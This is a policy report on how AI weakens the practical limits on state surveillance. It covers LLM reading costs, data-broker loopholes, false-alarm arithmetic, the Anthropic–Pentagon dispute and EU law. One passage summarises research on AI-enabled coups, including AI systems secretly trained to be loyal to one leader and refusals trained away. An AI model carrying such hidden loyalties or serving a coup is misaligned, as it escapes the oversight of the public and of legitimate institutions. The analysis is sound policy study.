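AI mainly weakens the practical limits on surveillance, which have probably protected ordinary people as much as the law has. An agency that is legally free to read a letter may still have nobody available to read it, but AI can do so at very little cost. AI also lets an agency run a large programme with a small staff, so fewer people could refuse an order or talk to a journalist. It is less useful for predicting who is dangerous, and somebody still has to arrest the people it identifies.

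### What close monitoring once cost

East Germany had fairly strict laws on the privacy of mail and phone calls, but they did little to restrain its secret police, the Stasi. *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv, describes most of the Stasi's mail opening and phone tapping as illegal. A shortage of staff held the Stasi back.

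The Stasi was short of staff despite its size. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the agency that formerly managed its files. East Germany had about 16 million people, so the Stasi had roughly one employee for every 180 inhabitants, and one employee or informer for every 57. The Soviet KGB had about one employee for every 600 people. At the East German rate, the United States would need 1.9 million secret police and 4 million informers.

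These ratios overstate how many people actually spied. The Stasi's payroll included passport inspectors and the shop assistants who served the party's leaders. About 30,000 of its helpers mainly lent it their flats, telephones or letterboxes, and fewer than 4,000 informers worked directly on people it considered enemies.

In the late 1980s the Stasi could tap at most 4,000 calls at once, and it had far too few people to analyse what it recorded. About 2,000 employees checked the mail. According to one internal Stasi thesis, a reader got through some 800 items a day, which the Bundesarchiv finds hard to believe. After 1983 the Stasi could hardly grow further because the state was running out of money.

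### The price of reading everything

If 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, each wrote 1,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, having an AI language model read it all would cost about $90,000 a day, or $33 million a year. Those 340 billion daily words are about 450 billion tokens, the units in which language models process text, each about three-quarters of an English word. The estimate uses OpenAI's price for its cheap GPT-5.6 Luna model, which has been $0.20 per million input tokens since July 30, 2026, down from $1.00, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a notice on the company's developer forum.

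The model would also have to record what it found, and a 50-token note on each person would add about $20,000 a day at Luna's price for writing. A government might want a more capable model for subtle judgements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists one at a promotional price of $4 per million tokens read. At that price, the reading would cost $1.8 million a day, or about $660 million a year, which a large country's intelligence services could afford. The same work would take 2.8 million people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

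This calculation leaves out several large costs. The government would first have to get the messages, many of which are encrypted, by hacking phones or compelling companies to help. Storing text is cheap, since a day of it would fit on one ordinary hard drive (about two terabytes), but speech and video recordings take up far more space. The government would probably run the model on its own computers to keep the messages secret, so its costs would differ from OpenAI's prices. It would also have to deal with the model's mistakes and pay people to act on the results.

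AI makes it much easier to read what surveillance collects, the step that overwhelmed the Stasi. The remaining obstacles are mostly access to the data and the means to act on it, so the companies that hold people's messages matter more, as do the laws that determine when those companies must hand them over.

### Old data and separate records

An agency can also use AI on data it already holds. An FBI search of Section 702 messages has to start with someone's name, number or address. A language model could instead start with a description, such as "people who have become angrier with the government since the spring", and produce the names, even from messages that have sat unread for years. A limit on new collection would not prevent such a search.

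Linking separate records may matter even more. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. One was Sfera, which the Moscow metro introduced so that passengers could pay by showing their faces. It also drew on other government records, including passport databases. By 2022 the authorities had used Sfera to find and detain 141 people for taking part in protests, a use that passengers who agreed to faster payment had no reason to expect. Former protesters also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

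The policing platform in Xinjiang combined location data, medical information, utility records and databases of second-hand cars. But the reports that Sania and colleagues cite suggest that it used fairly simple rules, not sophisticated predictions, to select people for detention. A government that has put enough records in one place may therefore not need very advanced AI to do great harm.

Sania and colleagues found weak safeguards and linked databases in democracies as well as autocracies, and concluded that regime type does not fully explain the danger. They chose their six cases partly because they were well documented, so the study can't show how much regime type matters. It also deliberately left out features that might prevent abuse. One finding favours democracies, since the only system that officials formally shut down was an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, after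 several audits for bias.

### Fewer people to refuse or leak

Many people used to know about any large surveillance programme, and a few of them, such as Christopher Pyle and Edward Snowden, told the public. As an invented example, suppose each person who knows about a secret programme independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63% if 1,000 people know, but only 2% if 20 do. The NSA's telegram programme, which had few insiders and never leaked, fits this pattern.

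AI would still leave some witnesses, because someone has to maintain the computers, and engineers often have wide access to the data on them. A programme with 20 insiders instead of 1,000 might have fewer potential leakers, but each could know much more about it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues, as Amodei does, that AI could free a ruler from depending on people who might refuse orders. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do the work of soldiers and officials, that leader would no longer need those people's consent. The paper also warns that someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others trust, or that a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself.

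East Germany's last months show what a government risks when it depends on people. As mass protests grew in 1989, the Stasi was heavily armed, but its officers did not resist when crowds occupied their offices. The Bundesarchiv describes them as frustrated and helpless. They were waiting for party instructions that never came, rather than refusing on principle. Even so, the regime could not count on them, and an automated system would not have become demoralised as they did.

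The argument is about what AI might do, and replacing an army would require machines that can use force. Surveillance requires much less, and software that can read messages is already on sale. But a government that wants to imprison its critics still needs police, guards and usually judges. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that even China relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police as well as cameras. Some abuse needs fewer people, and a small office with good software could now do to thousands of people much of what the FBI did to Martin Luther King.

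Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. In principle, developers could also train them to refuse to help with illegal surveillance, which would restore something like a clerk's ability to say no. This would work only as long as the people in charge of the model wanted it to, and a government with its own model could train the refusals away.

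Requiring a person to approve each decision is another possible safeguard, but it can become a formality. Sania and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. The military says that analysts checked whether each target met legal and internal rules. According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Lavender was used in war, not for domestic surveillance, but an official who must approve hundreds of names a day could easily start checking them just as briefly.

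### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI will disappoint autocrats because real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably find all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be right. The government can ignore the flags, which makes the system useless, or pursue them and anger thousands of innocent people.

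A democracy looking for terrorists would face the same problem. Scanning 340 million people at this accuracy would wrongly flag 3.4 million. Spending an hour on each would keep 1,700 investigators busy for a year, and an hour is probably too little to clear someone of planning an attack.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only if the accuracy stays the same. A system that was 99.99% accurate would wrongly flag about 100 people in their example, few enough for police to check. Their better reason for doubting that AI will reach that accuracy is that people adapt once they learn which words or journeys attract attention. They use code, change their routes or leave their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data to please their superiors, and a better model trained on that data will repeat the distortions.

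False alarms are also a much smaller problem when a government is looking for something common. They would matter much less in a search for everyone who dislikes the government, assuming that 30% of people do, than in the search for the ten threats.

| Whom the government seeks, per million people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people planning violence | About 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
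| 300,000 people who dislike the government | 297,000 | 7,000 | 98% |

With the same 99% accuracy, the system is nearly useless for finding plotters but would produce a very good list of critics. Amodei fears the second use most, and false alarms offer little protection against it. People might hide their opinions, but many would have expressed them before they knew anyone was reading.

False alarms also don't protect people whom officials have already chosen as targets. The FBI already knew who King was, and whoever hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone in Poland knew that he was running the opposition's campaign. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect. In most of the American and European abuses described earlier, officials had already chosen their targets.

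Their examples from autocracies show that surveillance has limits, but that false alarms are not always the reason. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The public found out, and the problem was that officials had misused the software, not that it had made a bad prediction. In Iran, cameras used to detect women without headscarves did not prevent the huge protests of January 2026, which the government put down with extreme violence.

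Recorded protests in China have also kept increasing, according to the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks them. Carrozza and colleagues take this as a sign that technological power is not the same as political control, though they accept that surveillance may have prevented other protests. They think AI could matter most in semi-democratic states that never built anything like China's network of local informants and officials, because these states can now buy part of that capability. But established democracies mostly lack such networks too, so the cost of the labour that surveillance used to require may have restrained them more than it restrained China.

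A democracy that acted on thousands of false alarms would face complaints and lawsuits, which could be a useful check. This check would work only if the people flagged noticed something, such as a police visit or a refused visa. If an agency merely stored the list of people flagged, they would notice nothing and have no reason to complain.

### AI as an auditor

Overseers could also use AI to read records cheaply. In 2021, the FBI ran nearly 3 million recorded searches for Americans, and reviewers could check only a small part of them. If the justification and case notes for each search came to 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna could read them all for about $3,000, and the stronger Sol for about $60,000. Either model could flag searches that seemed to lack a proper reason for human review. It might also find patterns that a random sample would miss, such as an officer repeatedly looking up the same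 woman.

But an automated auditor would need good records. It could not have examined the searches FBI agents made with a filter that recorded nothing. Sania and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a network of number-plate cameras that Flock Safety, an American company, runs in more than 6,000 cities. Police must enter a reason for each search, but investigations have found the reasons are often too vague to audit.

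AI could flag vague reasons for a search before the search runs instead of months later. An officer who typed only "investigation" would get no results until she gave a case number and explained the connection. Officers could have another AI write convincing explanations, so the AI checking them would need to compare each one with the case file. Even if it wrongly cleared 1% of improper searches, it would catch far more than an audit of a small sample, but officials might learn which explanations it accepted.

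The harder problem is who controls the AI auditor. If the agency chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what happens to its findings, the audit is another form of internal compliance. For the audit to count as oversight, someone outside the agency would need to run it, see the original records and be able to stop a search or report it to a court. AI could let a small watchdog check far more than it can now, but only if the watchdog already has those powers. A government willing to dismiss its inspectors could also cut off the auditor's access.

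## Does present law limit AI surveillance at home?

American law limits how federal agencies collect people's data much more than what they do with it afterwards. An agency generally needs a warrant to make a phone company reveal where a customer has been, but it can buy similar records from a data broker without one. Few rules limit what the agency may then use AI to infer from those records. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon moved to other suppliers. The European Union restricts police use of face recognition more tightly, but its AI law exempts national security.

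### Buying data instead of demanding it

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court's main case on location data, the justices ruled five to four that the government needs a warrant to demand a week or more of a person's phone location records. The FBI had suspected Timothy Carpenter in a series of robberies around Detroit and got 127 days of his records from phone companies, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. Earlier rulings had held that people lose constitutional protection for information they share with a company, such as a bank. The majority decided that location records are different because a phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes and people can hardly avoid carrying one. The majority said it was not considering collection for national security.

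In June 2026 the court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that the ruling covers demands for even a short location history, because a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

In both cases the government had forced a company to hand over records. Agencies argue that a purchase is different because brokers sell willingly to many customers and phone users have agreed to share their location with apps. Critics reply that people lose the same privacy whether the government demands their records or buys them. The critics' argument fits *Carpenter* better, since the court was protecting the phone's owner and not the phone company. But the justices have not ruled on purchases, so agencies follow their own reading.

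The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 has a similar gap. It generally stops phone and email companies from giving customers' records to the government without a legal order, but it lets them share many of the same records with private buyers. A broker can then sell the records to the government.

Suppose an agency wants to know who attended a protest in a city park. It would need a warrant to demand the list from Google, but it could instead buy location data collected by weather apps and games, pick out the phones that were in the park that afternoon, and see where each one spends the night. The data doesn't include names, but a home address is usually enough to identify the phone's owner. A language model could then read each person's public posts and summarise their politics. Agencies read the law as letting them buy and analyse the data in this way without a judge's approval.

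### What agencies have bought

The Pentagon admits buying commercial data but has not said how much. Just Security collects press reports about some of these purchases. In 2020, Motherboard revealed that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The command said it used the data for missions abroad. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing histories.

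The Defense Intelligence Agency buys phone location data that includes Americans' locations. It told Congress in 2021 that its staff had searched the Americans' data only five times in two and a half years. That suggests some restraint, but the agency was reporting on itself, and nobody publishes a yearly count of these searches like the one for the FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702.

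Immigration enforcement offers clearer examples of domestic use. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to link government and commercial records and find previously unknown connections between people. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had bought phone location data without completing the privacy assessments required by law. One official had used the data to track coworkers. ICE later said it had stopped using such data, but in 2025 it reportedly bought access to a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones. That year it also gave Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help officials choose whom to deport and track each case.

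ICE agents also carry an app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a photograph of someone's face with government databases. According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, ICE officials said that agents could treat a match as definitive even if the person had a birth certificate showing American citizenship. If he is right, a false match could lead agents to detain a citizen. These tools are aimed at people without legal status, but the app has to scan a face before anyone knows whose it is, and bulk location data covers both citizens and foreigners.

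### The agencies' own rules

For data they buy, intelligence agencies mostly follow a framework that the director of national intelligence issued in 2024. It calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data but does not classify phone locations as sensitive. Just Security points out that each agency decides for itself whether a dataset holds a "substantial" amount of Americans' personal information and which safeguards to apply. An agency can therefore comply with the framework while protecting very little.

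Rules on AI have become looser. In 2024 the Biden administration barred national security agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The agencies largely policed themselves, but the ban directly limited what they could use AI to find out. President Trump rescinded the policy on June 5, 2026. Its replacement, the memorandum NSPM-11, requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law when they use AI, but does not specify how. A more detailed framework was due in September.

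The Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate, comes closest of any statute to limiting inference. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech and religion. But it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement work, which an agency investigating "domestic terrorism" could easily claim. An agency might also argue that it keeps no record if a model works out people's politics on request and saves nothing.

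Legal limits on surveillance matter more as AI gets better at drawing inferences from data. Older software linked datasets by matching a name or phone number. Just Security cites studies in which language models matched anonymous accounts to their owners' LinkedIn profiles and identified some people in interviews that researchers had stripped of identifying details. Other studies found that models can infer political views from text that never states them. The models are also often wrong and overconfident, so an analyst who trusts them could put the wrong person on a watchlist.

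In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. A broader bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending but will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own police. A ban on purchases would help a great deal, but it would not cover data that agencies already hold.

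### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military officials had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while these limits were in force and had not called the limits a security risk.

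In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He said that if the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier it considers a danger to its systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26.

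The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on March 3. The day after, his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

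OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the evening of February 27, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's position (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said its agreement also limited domestic surveillance. But the original wording covered only "private information", according to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), so it did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers.

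OpenAI and the Department of War revised their deal after heavy criticism. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the new wording bans domestic surveillance of Americans with its tools, including through purchased data. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. These are improvements, since purchased data was the largest gap. But the text The Decoder quotes bans only surveillance that is "intentionally" domestic and tracking that is "deliberate". Intelligence agencies already call the Americans' messages they collect under Section 702 "incidental", so they could excuse a great deal of surveillance under the deal in the same way.

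By May the Pentagon had deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks.

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had based the label on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Federal court in California, August 27 | D.C. appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
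| Law | A military procurement law, Section 3252 | A 2018 federal procurement law, Section 4713 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Blocked the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the first label | Upheld the second label, by two votes to one |

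In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She noted that a few days before Hegseth called the company a threat, he had proposed a step that would have treated it as essential to national security. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who partly blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, because the company cannot reach a model once it runs on military systems.

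In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered what Anthropic might do to future versions of Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The Pentagon would need new versions because it could not rely on models "trapped in amber", a phrase of his quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas thought good motives made no difference under the 2018 law.

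Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with the nearby terms in the law, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

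Both rulings can stand because each concerns a different law, and Congress gave the D.C. court sole authority over labels under the 2018 law. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Under the two rulings, civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for other customers, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin thought the government was punishing criticism, while the appeals judges thought it was reacting to a refusal to accept a contract term. The two cases involve overlapping events, and a higher court may have to choose between these accounts.

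Both disputes are unresolved. The government had appealed Lin's temporary order of March, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. court. On October 13 the company asked all of that court's judges to rehear the D.C. case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the judges to grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

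### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon says the ban on mass surveillance was unnecessary because the law and its own policies already forbid such surveillance. It also says elected leaders and their appointees, not a company's executives, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Commanders need to know that software will work in the middle of an operation. Michael's doubts grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

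In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government, but the concern is reasonable. Michael also says that Anthropic offered to consider exceptions if officials phoned to ask, which would be a strange arrangement in wartime.

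Anthropic replies that "lawful" is too weak a limit when the law is out of date. It argues that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, such as combining bought records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The company also thought Claude was not reliable enough for either of the uses it banned. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. On this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell a particular service.

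The Pentagon's first claim, that mass surveillance is already illegal, depends on what counts as mass surveillance. Just Security reports that officials do not count large purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. If that is their definition, the claim may be true, but the ban would not cover the surveillance most in dispute. Neither court had to decide whether such surveillance would be lawful, because both cases were about procurement.

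The claim that a company should not set policy is stronger. A government could not function if every supplier had a veto, and a different company might use its veto to protect its friends or its profits. But this only justifies buying from someone else, not barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. Lawfare took roughly this position early in the dispute, arguing that there were real problems with Claude's reliability as a supply but that the punishment went beyond the law. The D.C. court has since rejected part of that legal argument.

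Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, welcomed his company's revised contract but said that people should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies. Anthropic's terms also left a lot unsettled. They banned "mass" surveillance of Americans but allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, which includes many Americans' messages.

### A supplier's refusal as a check

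Anthropic could refuse to agree to a use, but it could not check whether the Pentagon kept to the agreement. According to Lin's order, the limits were purely contractual, and the company could neither read the military's prompts nor enforce the terms through its software. If an analyst had used Claude to profile protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. A supplier's contract is a poor substitute for oversight because the supplier has no right to see the files.

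The Pentagon could also replace Anthropic quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, according to Michael, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other companies by September. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. Using several suppliers is sensible for a military, but it also means that one company's refusal will matter less next time. Similarly, after September 11, the NSA reportedly got call records from other phone companies when Qwest declined to provide its customers' records.

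Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company with less money or conviction would probably have signed, and most of Anthropic's competitors accepted "lawful" use as the limit. A supplier can also change its mind when it gets new owners or needs the business.

The refusal did draw public attention to commercial data, which Congress had neglected since 2024, and the criticism that followed led OpenAI and the Pentagon to cover that data in their contract. It also produced court records that show how the Pentagon negotiates. A supplier has more power when nobody else can match its product. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk, the NSA reportedly began using the company's new Mythos model. Even then, the supplier is better placed to alert the public than to stop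 a determined government. A statute would bind every supplier, including any the Pentagon switched to.

### What Europe forbids

The EU has such a statute for some kinds of surveillance. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use needs approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours and delete the results if approval is refused. The exceptions apply only in countries whose own law allows them.

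The act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage. It bans using biometric data to sort people by their political opinions or religion, though this would not stop a model from inferring someone's politics from their writing. European data protection law applies to police whether they demand personal data or buy it, so police cannot avoid the rules by buying data as easily as they can in the United States.

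These bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The act is more lenient on face searches of recorded footage, which it classes as "high-risk" and allows with safeguards and, usually, approval. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The proposal left the ban on live recognition in place.

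The AI Act's largest exception is for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the American dispute could not take the same shape in Europe. But the act would not have supplied the limits Anthropic wanted, because it excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The exception also means the act does little to stop Germany's domestic intelligence service from matching faces against internet images under the law passed in November. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, but a challenge under either can take years.

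Hungary tested the limits of the police rules almost immediately. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's government passed a law against Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said this broke the AI Act because attending a banned march is far from a serious crime. Its legality under the act depended partly on whether police matched faces live or later from recordings, which the act treats differently. More than 100,000 people reportedly marched in Budapest that June, and the police then announced that they would not penalise them.
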